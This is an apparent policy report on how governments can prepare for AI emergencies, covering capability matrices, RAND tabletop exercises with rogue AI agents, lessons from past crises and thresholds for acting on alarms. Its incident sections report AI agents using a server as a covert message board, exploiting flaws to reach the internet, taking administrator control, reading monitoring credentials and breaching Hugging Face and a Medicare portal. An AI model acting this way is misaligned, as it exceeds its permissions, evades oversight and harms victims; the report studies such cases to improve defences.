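| Do-no-harm | is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
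| Load-bearing | is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | is at least partly effective and has no substitute, in an existential scenario |

The no-regret rule is weaker than its name suggests. It accepts side effects that Mengesha and colleagues label "significant", the middle of the scale. It also counts only successes, so a capability that passes in most scenarios loses no points for doing severe damage in the rest. A cautious planner would check the failures separately.

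### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of outside experts. They acknowledge that the results are therefore illustrative. The full exercise would rate all 65 capabilities against each of 28 scenarios, or 1,820 pairs, and each pair would need several raters.

Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If the raters were right that none of the 12 had a substitute, a gap in any one could make the whole response fail. Suppose each of the 12 has a 95 per cent chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all 12 work is then 0.95¹², or about 54 per cent. If each had a 99 per cent chance, the figure would be about 89 per cent. Finding substitutes may therefore be worth as much to a government as improving the capabilities it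 already has.

Most of the 13 would also be hard to improvise. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could put together in time was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for power concentration. It was below 40 per cent for biological and cyber threats, where existing institutions could meet more of the need.

Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, led the rankings under most rules. Mengesha and colleagues infer that a government could start there before it has agreed on its attitude to risk. The rules agree partly because four of the five set the same minimum for effectiveness. The decisive-only rule sets a higher minimum and gives a different answer, which suggests that coordination helps in almost all scenarios but rarely ends a crisis by itself. Institutional mobilisation met this higher minimum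 in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed systems met it in 32 per cent, the most of any capability.

That is still a good reason to start with coordination, since naming a lead institution in advance takes few resources. The capabilities needed only in existential scenarios were also few, and all were forms of containment aimed at computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure.

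### Britain's 2030 scenarios and capabilities assessment

Britain already has two of the pieces this method needs. The first is a set of futures, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which came out in June:

- In Slow Burn, AI progress slows and causes less disruption than people expected.
- In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but security measures struggle to contain many harms.
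- In Augmented Growth, progress continues, labour markets adapt and humans still oversee most tasks.
- In Transformation Economy, AI displaces workers widely and most of the profits go overseas.
- In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and systems that don't act as intended pose severe risks.

The Government Office for Science built its scenarios with a method similar to the one Mengesha and colleagues use. For the original 2023 set, officials took five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, and experts voted to choose five of the remaining 13. The 2026 update treats labour displacement as a separate uncertainty, bringing the total to six. The office does not estimate how likely each scenario is, and it leaves out UK government action so that departments can test their own policies against each future.

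The Take-Off scenario is the closest to a joint breakdown, because it combines widespread job losses with AI systems that may not be controllable. The scenarios cover public legitimacy less well. One of the six uncertainties is whether the public will trust AI, but none is whether people will follow the government's instructions, so a planner would have to add that. The scenarios also describe what the world might be like in 2030, so planning for a crisis means adding an event to one of them, such as a payment outage in Transformation Economy.

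Mengesha and colleagues checked their library of crises against these five futures and found that every crisis could happen in at least two of them. Few fit Slow Burn, though, so a minister who expects slow progress could still dismiss much of the list.

The second piece is a regular test of what the government can do. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports that the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated team challenged the findings (red-teaming). The assessment is internal, so outsiders can't see which capabilities fell short.

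It measures preparedness against reasonable worst cases in the national planning assumptions. If AI remains classed as a chronic risk, preparedness for an AI emergency may go untested unless the emergency's effects resemble those of a listed risk, such as a national power cut. Preparing for shared effects helps, and the 2026 guide recommends it, but a government that can cope with a power cut may still have no way to stop the AI system that caused it. The Cabinet Office is reviewing its risk method to consider several scenarios for each risk, with changes from 2027. That would be a natural time to add AI emergencies.

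### A small worked matrix

The invented example below has four capabilities and four scenarios. The first number in each cell is effectiveness and the second is side effects, both on the three-point scales above. "Essential" means no substitute exists, and a dash means the scenario does not require the capability. In the joint breakdown, copies of an AI system are running in many data centres, payments are down and most people are ignoring official instructions.

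| Capability | Payment outage | Uncontrolled AI in one data centre | Forged official warnings | Joint breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared crisis centre | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1, essential |
| Emergency payments | 3, 1, essential | – | – | 2, 1, essential |
| Verified warning channel | 2, 1 | – | 3, 1, essential | 1, 1 |
| Regional power and network cut-off | – | 3, 3 | – | 3, 3, essential |

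Suppose the government can afford three of the four capabilities. Under the no-regret rule, the crisis centre passes in four scenarios, emergency payments and the warning channel each pass in two, and the cut-off passes in none because its side effects are always severe. The government therefore funds the first three.

The worst-case rule tests each capability against the most severe scenario in the set, assumed here to be the joint breakdown, although that need not be existential. The crisis centre, emergency payments and the cut-off all pass. The warning channel fails because by then few people believe any official message, so the government buys the cut-off instead.

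The no-regret purchase leaves the government unable to stop the AI system in a joint breakdown. The worst-case purchase leaves it without its best defence against forged warnings, which might be the more common problem and might help cause the breakdown if they continued long enough. The crisis centre and emergency payments are worth having under either rule, so the government can start on them while ministers argue about the fourth purchase.

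If an economic measure gave hospitals backup power and households a few days' supplies, the side effects of a regional cut-off might fall from three to two. The cut-off would then pass the no-regret rule in two scenarios, as many as emergency payments or the warning channel.

The scores in the matrix also depend heavily on which scenarios are included. Adding three more kinds of payment outage would raise the score for emergency payments from two to five, even with no change in real-world conditions.

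### What separate plans miss

Planning for each domain separately can hide a shortage. Suppose a country has 30 engineers who can rebuild computer systems after a serious attack. The finance ministry's plan for a payment outage needs 20 of them, the plan for an uncontrolled AI system also needs 20, and the plan for restoring trusted public communications needs five. Each plan passes when tested alone, but a joint breakdown would require 45 engineers, 15 more than the country has.

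The pilot's matrix would not show this either, because it records only whether a government needs a capability. A later audit would check how much of it the government has. Planners could add quantities to the matrix, total them across all the events that might happen in the same week, and decide in advance who gets the engineers first. They could also train more engineers, or find tasks in each plan that less specialised staff could do.

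Another problem is that the pilot's raters score each capability assuming that the necessary later steps will work. This keeps the scores comparable and is reasonable in a crisis limited to one domain, but it is too optimistic in a joint breakdown. For example, a rater may judge a shutdown order effective by assuming that engineers will restore hospital systems afterwards, when those engineers may be busy with the payment network. Rating each capability again, this time assuming the later steps fail, would show which ones depend on those steps.

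Britain's arrangements have some of the same weakness, although officials have begun to address it. Each risk belongs to a lead department. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 inquiry, the UK Government reported that the Cabinet Office had written a separate central plan for each catastrophic risk and mapped response plans and capabilities for impacts that cascade from one area to another. That map is the obvious place to look for engineers, generators or contractors that appear in more than one plan.

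The 2026 guide advises infrastructure operators to consider how their plans would work if several emergencies, such as power and water outages, happened together. A government could test its own plans the same way by adding joint breakdown as a fifth threat class. Its three axes might be whether the breakdown takes days or years, whether one event causes all the failures or each causes the next, and whether the AI system runs in one place or many. That would add eight scenarios to the library, and each would require the three planning teams to share one list of staff and equipment.

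## What exercises and past crises show about advance plans

A government can use a planning matrix to identify which capabilities it needs, but not to find out whether its officials could use them together under pressure. Evidence on that comes partly from rehearsals of AI crises, which several groups have now run. It also comes from real emergencies that had other causes but show what happened to earlier plans when people needed them.

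### RAND's rehearsal of an attack by rogue AI agents

RAND runs a series of tabletop exercises called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at every intellectual task, though RAND notes that experts disagree about the definition. Each exercise lasts two hours and its 10 to 16 players don't need to prepare, so RAND can repeat it with many groups. Rich Girven, of the RAND team, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in the first year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of runs in total.

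The scenario closest to a joint breakdown is Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of it over two months from spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President in a security crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. An expert briefed the players on events, and they asked questions, discussed options their staffs had supposedly prepared, and recommended a course of action.

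In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are under way around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, are spreading through computer systems worldwide, and have taken over factories. The agents' motives are unknown.

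Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US government officials, including seven who had held senior posts. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials played in the fourth run, which had no analysts. The first three runs are therefore better evidence of how policy researchers think than of how a cabinet would behave.

Players cared most about who had launched the attack, because the responses they preferred for each attacker were incompatible. If the attacker was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government that had just mobilised against China could hardly ask it for close cooperation a few days later.

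The players wanted the government to invest in tracing attacks to their source faster. A year later, Hugging Face could not identify its attacker until OpenAI came forward, so the fastest way to trace an attack may be for developers to check their own systems and report what they find.

Players named several measures that made sense whoever was responsible: hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. They called these no-regret options, although isolating a data centre could harm hospitals that rely on it.

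The players also disagreed about what to ask of the public, whose reaction they discussed in only two of the four runs. Some thought the threat might justify a form of civil defence in which people destroyed dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. The groups in those two runs did not reach agreement, but both wanted a plan for communicating with the public.

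The players also could not estimate the social and economic effects of their own emergency measures, so they asked for more analysis. A group that had met to deal with a technical threat therefore also needed answers about the economy and public cooperation.

### What RAND concluded should be ready

Smith and colleagues drew three main priorities from the discussions:

- the ability to analyse an unfamiliar AI model and a cyberattack quickly, probably with help from AI companies, since they employ most of the experts;
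- infrastructure that can survive such an attack, with secure communications and backup systems;
- a detailed plan for finding compromised machines, tracking them and shutting them down.

They also list playbooks, or step-by-step plans for particular tasks, which cover public messaging, rapid contact with other governments, the shutdown of vulnerable infrastructure, rules for engaging an AI adversary, and ways to keep developing defensive AI during a cyberattack. The last could conflict with a shutdown. If defensive AI runs in the data centres that officials want to isolate, somebody has to decide which ones stay on.

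These lists record what players wanted, which doesn't mean any item would work. Notetakers also recorded needs that the discussion only implied, so the lists partly reflect the judgement of RAND's analysts. As a better test, Smith and colleagues propose running the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities in place. If players who can identify the attacker quickly still make the same choices, money for faster attribution might be better spent elsewhere.

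### Other published exercises

In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, China launches a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have built it already and asks the US government for support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players in six runs could not easily judge whether such technical claims were true. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or slow down China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

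*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of the Viral Uplift scenario with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus that AI helped to create is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether AI was a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also be useful in a natural outbreak.

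In all three scenarios, players' advice depended on facts they could not quickly establish: who launched the attack, whether a company really had AGI, or how much AI had changed the biological threat. This is a good reason to decide in advance how much evidence a drastic action requires.

In spring 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, ran a full-day exercise on AI scenarios with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls on governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately, but describes its findings as preliminary.

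### What AI companies are rehearsing

Frontier developers hold exercises too, but the public knows little about them. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article of 9 October, reports that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies are privately working through scenarios for a catastrophic AI event and the public and political revolt that might follow.

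OpenAI has confirmed only part of this. A spokesperson told Axios that the company holds preparedness exercises in which teams work through a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable". The statement doesn't mention a revolt. Anthropic declined to comment.

The rest comes from people Curi does not name. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expect it within six to 12 months. The planners assume that Democrats will do well in the midterm elections and then try to shut down AI quickly. They expect Congress to find this difficult because the economy depends heavily on investment in AI infrastructure and many open-weight models are already in circulation.

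Curi also reports that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The companies know that regulation cannot pass now, but want to shape the proposals that politicians will turn to after a disaster. If that is accurate, much of the effort is preparation for lobbying, which does little to help a hospital that has lost its computer systems.

Drafting rules in advance may still be an effective strategy, because governments in a crisis tend to use whatever is already available. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, concludes from three past crises that new rules work best when they build on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. It cites an American-led draft to limit hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, which was ready years before governments had the political will to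 adopt it in 2016. Agreement then came relatively quickly. Legislators who don't want to depend on a company's draft after an AI disaster would need to have their own ready.

### What a rehearsal can and cannot show

Exercises are good at exposing gaps. In Robot Insurgency, players wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure before the agents reached it. They had no list of what to disconnect, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors. A real committee could waste hours on the same problem. Exercises can also reveal that two officials each think the other is in charge, or that nobody has the legal power to give an order the plan relies on.

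Repeating an exercise makes it more likely that players will notice flaws in a plan. Players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency recommended large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments. Players in only one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks needed for it. Suppose that each group has a one in four chance of noticing such a flaw. The chance that nobody notices it would be 75 per cent after one run, 32 per cent after four and about 6 per cent after ten.

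Repeating an exercise cannot show how likely the event is, because the scenario assumes that it happens. Girven describes the aim of RAND's series as preparedness rather than prediction. The companies' exercises have the same limit. If insiders expect a disaster within a year, they need evidence from outside these exercises.

Exercises are also little help in predicting how people behave under real stress. The players in Robot Insurgency discussed attacking the agents with electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They could discuss this calmly because no patients were at risk and the exercise would end that day. Real ministers might hesitate much longer, or act more rashly after several nights without sleep. A tabletop exercise doesn't test equipment either, so a timed trial is needed to find out whether a data centre can disconnect an AI system in ten minutes.

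Even an exercise that finds the right problem is useful only if someone then fixes it, as Britain learned from its preparations for pandemic influenza.

### Britain's influenza plan and Covid-19

Britain entered 2020 with a reputation as well prepared for a pandemic. The 2019 Global Health Security Index had ranked it second in the world. It had a pandemic influenza strategy from 2011 and stocks of antiviral drugs and protective equipment.

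Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its Module 1 report, *The Resilience and Preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its strategy was designed for influenza and assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, so it was mostly a plan for coping with the results. It was out of date and hard to adapt, and the government largely abandoned it when Covid arrived. Hallett also criticised it for paying too little attention to the economic and social effects of the response. A plan for AI containment could easily neglect the same kinds of effects.

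The risk assessment had encouraged this narrow focus. The public *National Risk Register* of 2017 estimated 20,000 to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza but up to 100 from a new infectious disease other than influenza. The second estimate gave officials little reason to prepare for mass testing or long-term isolation.

Two exercises in 2016 had exposed gaps in Britain's pandemic planning. In February health officials rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice and saw the need for a plan that compared quarantine with self-isolation. In October more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic. It showed that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. Most of the recommendations from Cygnus had not been fully carried out when Covid arrived, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving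 the European Union without a deal.

Britain then had to improvise a national testing and contact-tracing system, a lockdown and a scheme to pay the wages of people who could not work. Some of the influenza work did help. A pandemic influenza bill that officials had already drafted became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within days in March 2020.

The delay made protective equipment more expensive. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, found in *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) that the government spent £12.5 billion between February and July 2020 on items that would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices. Some of the extra £10 billion was unavoidable, since no stockpile would have covered every need, but a larger and more varied one would have saved a great deal.

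Deaths are harder to attribute to the influenza plan. The Inquiry's second report, in 2025, cited modelling suggesting that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Hesitation by ministers and poor data also contributed to that delay, so the plan was not solely responsible for those deaths.

*Insights from the UK COVID-19 Inquiry on Pandemic Lessons* (Posta, 2026) summarises a discussion among risk specialists who, much like Hallett, concluded that the virus was new but the failures came from long-standing weaknesses in the system. AI planners also can't know the details of the next incident, but they can check whether anyone has acted on the last exercise.

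### The financial crisis and WannaCry

Chatham House chose three crises that drew different responses. It calls the response to Covid improvised, the response to the 2007–08 financial crisis interventionist, and the response to the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack networked. Three cases chosen this way can't establish a general rule, but they show what earlier preparation contributed.

Britain already had deposit insurance when the financial crisis began, but it covered only the first £2,000 of a customer's savings in full and 90 per cent of the next £33,000, so anyone with more than £2,000 in a failing bank stood to lose money. When news broke in September 2007 that the lender Northern Rock needed emergency support, customers queued to withdraw their savings. The Treasury improvised a full guarantee three days after the queues formed, and they soon disappeared, but customers had already withdrawn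 billions of pounds. The government also had no special legal procedure for taking over a failing bank. It needed an emergency law to nationalise Northern Rock in February 2008 and created a permanent procedure a year later.

A guarantee has to be convincing before people panic. Northern Rock's customers had a deposit guarantee, but the limits on its coverage gave them a reason to withdraw their money. A plan can therefore fail because one number, such as a coverage limit, is badly chosen, even when the institution and money behind the plan are sound.

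International coordination was better prepared, because the G20 already brought together finance ministers from the largest economies. In November 2008, the group's leaders met for the first time. Chatham House adds that regulators gave technical experts a larger role after the crisis, and that fraud investigations produced the evidence for reform. It treats these networks as models for AI, where governments would need similar contacts.

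WannaCry spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows in May 2017. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. The attack affected at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017).

The health department had a plan that set out national and local responsibilities for responding to a cyberattack, but had never tested it locally. When the attack came, nobody was immediately sure who should lead. Many staff had lost their email, so they improvised by messaging on their own phones. The biggest help came partly by luck. A security researcher registered a web address he had found in the malicious software, and this turned out to stop the software from spreading.

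Chatham House highlights the technical experts who worked together across borders without waiting for diplomats, and the central role of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had opened only months earlier. But these experts faced software that behaved the same way everywhere and had a working off switch, and an AI system might have neither weakness.

### Are contingency plans fantasy documents?

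In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke argues that organisations often have to show that they can control a danger even when they have no relevant experience of it. They respond by writing what he calls "fantasy documents", plans that reassure the public and the organisation itself but have little chance of working. Many of the planners believe in their plans.

One of his main cases is the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that ran aground in Alaska in 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The consortium that ran the oil terminal had an approved plan to get equipment to a spill within about five hours. But the barge meant to carry the equipment was out of service, and the response took more than twice that long. The plan also treated a huge spill as a bigger version of the small ones that crews knew how to clean up, so even a prompt response could have recovered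 only part of the oil.

Clarke finds the same reasoning in American plans for nuclear war, in which planners treated evacuating a city under nuclear threat much like evacuating after an ordinary disaster. Planners for AI could be criticized for the same thing. They draw on cyberattacks, pandemics and bank runs because nobody has experienced a joint breakdown, and the comparisons may fail where AI differs. For example, an AI system might notice the response and adapt to it, which an oil spill cannot do.

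Fantasy documents also make it easier to continue a dangerous activity. Alaska's plan helped persuade people that tankers could operate safely. A frontier developer could similarly reassure a regulator by mentioning its crisis exercises without revealing whether anyone did well in them.

Clarke's argument is strongest against plans that nobody has funded or tested. Changes in Alaska after 1989 partly answer it. The same consortium set up a permanent response organisation with its own escort vessels and equipment, and hundreds of local fishing boats now train with it. The organisation can't guarantee the clean-up of another huge spill, but inspectors can count the boats and time the drills.

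The same features would help distinguish a usable AI plan from a fantasy document. The table applies them to an invented plan for disconnecting an AI system from a data centre that also serves hospitals.

| Part of the plan | Fantasy version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | "Agencies will coordinate." | A named official, with a deputy, can give the order at any hour. |
| Stocks | "Hospitals will use backup systems." | Each hospital has paid for backups that last three days. |
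| Test | Officials discuss the plan once a year. | Engineers disconnect a live system without warning and record the time. |
| Follow-up | A report lists the lessons. | Each fault has a budget and a deadline, and engineers repeat the test. |

The follow-up row matters because Cygnus was a large test, honestly carried out, and still too little changed afterwards. A government could make a repeat less likely by requiring a minister to explain every missed deadline to Parliament.

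Ownership is probably the easiest of the four to fix. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) draw partly on five RAND exercises to recommend a basic standard for smaller organisations that use AI. It includes a named executive responsible for AI risks, an inventory of AI uses and a procedure for people to override consequential systems. A hospital could start on all three without waiting for a new law.

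None of this fully answers Clarke, because nobody can rehearse a joint breakdown at full scale, and parts that work separately may still fail together. Planners can make exercises more realistic by testing two parts at once, for example by disconnecting a hospital from its cloud provider on a day when its managers can't use their normal phones. They can also publish what went wrong, leaving out details that would help an attacker, so that it is much harder to use a plan that failed its last test as reassurance.

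## Early-warning indicators and the thresholds for acting on them

Even a well-tested plan fails if nobody starts it in time. In two incidents in 2026, weeks passed between an AI agent's first unauthorised step and any effective response.

### Two incidents, from occurrence to notification

The attack on Hugging Face had a long run-up, which OpenAI described in a technical report in August. On 12 May an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note on an internal server asking for it. The server was meant only to supply software packages, but other agents found notes like this and added their own, turning it into an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access.

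On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to agents in a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic made the server unavailable, and responders then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later agents regained internet access through a different flaw.

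They broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to AI software that separates real security signals from routine noise. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network only on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports an even earlier sign. An outside researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that agents used two hijacked accounts to probe Hugging Face on 13 May. He thinks catching this could have prevented the July breach. He may be right, but OpenAI caught the signs of 26 May and 27 June and carried on, so one more alert might have made no difference.

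There were no alerts in the Australian case. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of its agents' activity, but did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September.

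| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI detects it | 19 July, 8 days after the break-in began | By 12 August, up to 54 days later |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July, after 9 days | 10 September, after 83 days |

OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI then emailed its warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it about a day and a half later. They took the portal offline on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office heard on 19 September.

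The agent had read aggregate statistics, file names, and parts of the server's internal program files and settings. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister calling the impact "relatively minor". But a warning about a far worse breach could have gone to the same inbox.

### Indicators for each domain

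Unauthorised actions by AI agents are the obvious technical indicator, but there is no complete public count. The number reported depends on how hard developers look and what they admit, so a rise could mean worse behaviour or better monitoring. The time taken to detect an incident is easier to interpret, although it leaves out incidents nobody has found yet.

Safety evaluations can give earlier warning because developers run many of them before release. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that no model released before 2026 completed it. Two models released in April 2026 did. Other evaluations are hard to compare across companies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a review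 in which no developer's report met a standard set of criteria for describing chemical and biological tests.

Economic data are better, but few series distinguish an AI shock from an ordinary one. The US Department of Labor counts new claims for unemployment benefit, which rise after layoffs but miss people who were never hired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, look for a fall in hiring by tracking young workers in jobs that AI can partly do. Credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay over the government's rate, can widen within hours, and the ICE BofA high-yield index tracks them for American companies. Information on payment outages is patchier, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee had to write to British banks to get it.

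Public legitimacy is the hardest of the three domains to measure. The Pew Research Center surveys Americans on their trust in the federal government, and the Crowd Counting Consortium, an academic project, counts protests in the United States. Planners would learn more from how many people follow official instructions, but that evidence comes mostly from special studies, such as the survey in *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK* (Smith, Potts and colleagues, 2021). Governments could collect more of it by recording how many people act on each flood warning or product recall.

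The table gives a calm level and a crisis level for unemployment claims and credit spreads, which change too fast for a single reading to mean much.

| Domain | Indicator | Source | Updated | Latest or reference value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Unauthorised agent actions | Developers' disclosures | Irregularly | OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September 2026 | Depends on how hard developers look |
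| Technical | Time to detection | OpenAI; Information Age | After an incident | 8 days; up to 54 days | Omits undiscovered incidents |
| Technical | Safety evaluations | AISI's network attack, in Anterola and colleagues | With new models | Claude Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 attempts (spring 2026) | Result depends on the computing budget |
| Economic | New unemployment claims | US Department of Labor | Weekly | About 211,000 a week just before Covid; over 6 million at the 2020 peak | Miss people who never got hired |
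| Economic | Employment in exposed jobs | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Irregularly | Workers aged 22–25 were 19% below their peers (August 2026) | AI may not be the cause |
| Economic | Credit spreads | ICE BofA high-yield index | Daily | Under 4 percentage points before Covid; nearly 11 in March 2020 | React to any bad news |
| Economic | Payment outages | Treasury Committee | One-off request | At least 803 hours at nine UK banks and building societies, January 2023 to February 2025 | No regular public count |
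| Social | Trust in government | Pew | About once a year | 17% of Americans (September 2025) | Distrustful people may still comply |
| Social | Protests | Crowd Counting Consortium | Monthly | 2,085 in February 2025; 937 in February 2017 | Protesters may still comply |
| Social | Compliance with instructions | Smith, Potts and colleagues | One-off study | 43% of people with Covid symptoms said they isolated fully (2020–21) | People report on themselves |

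### How often an alarm is right

When threats are rare, most alarms can be false even if the system catches 90 per cent of real threats. Suppose a threat is real in 1 per cent of months, and the alarm sounds by mistake in 5 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 months, 10 contain a real threat, and the alarm sounds in nine of them. It also sounds in about 50 of the 990 months without one. Only nine of about 59 alarms, or 15 per cent, are therefore correct.

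If a second alarm is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently, both sound in about eight of the 10 months with a real threat (0.9 × 0.9) and in about 2.5 of the quiet ones (0.05 × 0.05). When both sound, the threat is therefore real about 77 per cent of the time. But officials who wait for both alarms miss 19 per cent of real threats instead of 10 per cent.

This improvement depends on the two alarms going wrong for different reasons. If both read the same log, a fault in it could set off both. If they always agree, the second adds no information. Suppose instead that the second alarm sounds in half of the quiet months in which the first one does. Double false alarms then occur in about 25 quiet months instead of 2.5, and a double alarm is right only about 25 per cent of the time.

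Two tools built on the same AI model may share blind spots, and an attack can compromise several alarms at once. OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials from the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A single rumour can also set off alarms in several domains. If people wrongly believe that AI has corrupted a bank's records, credit spreads may widen, payments may stall and protesters may gather on the same day. The finance ministry should respond to the resulting bank run, but the three signals together are not evidence that an AI system is out of control.

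More independent warnings may require sources outside the company's own software. Wasil and colleagues proposed regular government interviews with developers' employees, auditors inside the companies, and a hotline with trained staff. An employee can report a problem to the hotline even if the monitoring tool misses it.

Adding indicators also adds false alarms. If each of the 10 indicators in the table independently gave a false alarm in 5 per cent of months, about 40 per cent of months would have at least one. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards.

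These results depend heavily on the base rate. If a threat were real in 5 per cent of months, a single alarm would be right about 49 per cent of the time. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models hacked real systems during tests, so the rate for small incidents is probably well above 1 per cent a month. An alarm about a small incident is therefore more credible than an equally accurate alarm about a catastrophe.

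### When to act on an alarm

An alarm that is probably false can still justify action if acting is cheap. Let p be the probability that the threat is real and L the loss if it is real and nobody acts. Acting costs C and averts a share r of the loss. Doing nothing then costs pL on average, while acting costs C plus whatever loss remains, so acting is cheaper if

C + p(1 − r)L < pL

which simplifies to

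p > C/(rL)

Suppose the possible loss is £2 billion. Pausing one set of tests costs £10 million and would avert half the loss, so it is worth doing if the probability of the loss is above 1 per cent. A single alarm that is right 15 per cent of the time is enough to justify it. Shutting down a region's data centres costs £1 billion and would avert 90 per cent of the loss, which raises the threshold to about 56 per cent. Two independent alarms would put the probability above that threshold, but two alarms with a shared fault would put it at only 25 per cent.

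On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had an alarm and also knew that agents were using the message board to move through the network. They would probably have lost little by stopping one test, so the rule favours stopping it even if a serious attack seemed unlikely. The rule would not have helped if they had badly underestimated the possible loss from an attack, which is easy to do before a similar one has happened.

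The formula can also justify almost any action on almost any evidence if officials make L large enough. For catastrophic threats, it therefore works best for choosing between reversible measures. Drastic measures should also have to meet a minimum standard of evidence.

Conditions in the other domains can also change each input. People who have experienced one needless shutdown may be slower to obey the next order, and C should include this effect. Hospital backups reduce C. If data centre operators ignore the order and r falls from 90 to 50 per cent, the threshold for the regional shutdown rises from 56 to 100 per cent, so the government should never order it. A trigger that officials agree on in calm conditions may therefore be wrong in a joint breakdown, and the plan should state the conditions it assumes.

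The warning time must also exceed the response time, which includes noticing the warning, checking it and making a decision. Otherwise r is close to zero and even cheap actions fail the rule. Services Australia took more than five days after OpenAI's email to take the portal offline, so its response could not have stopped a two-day attack.

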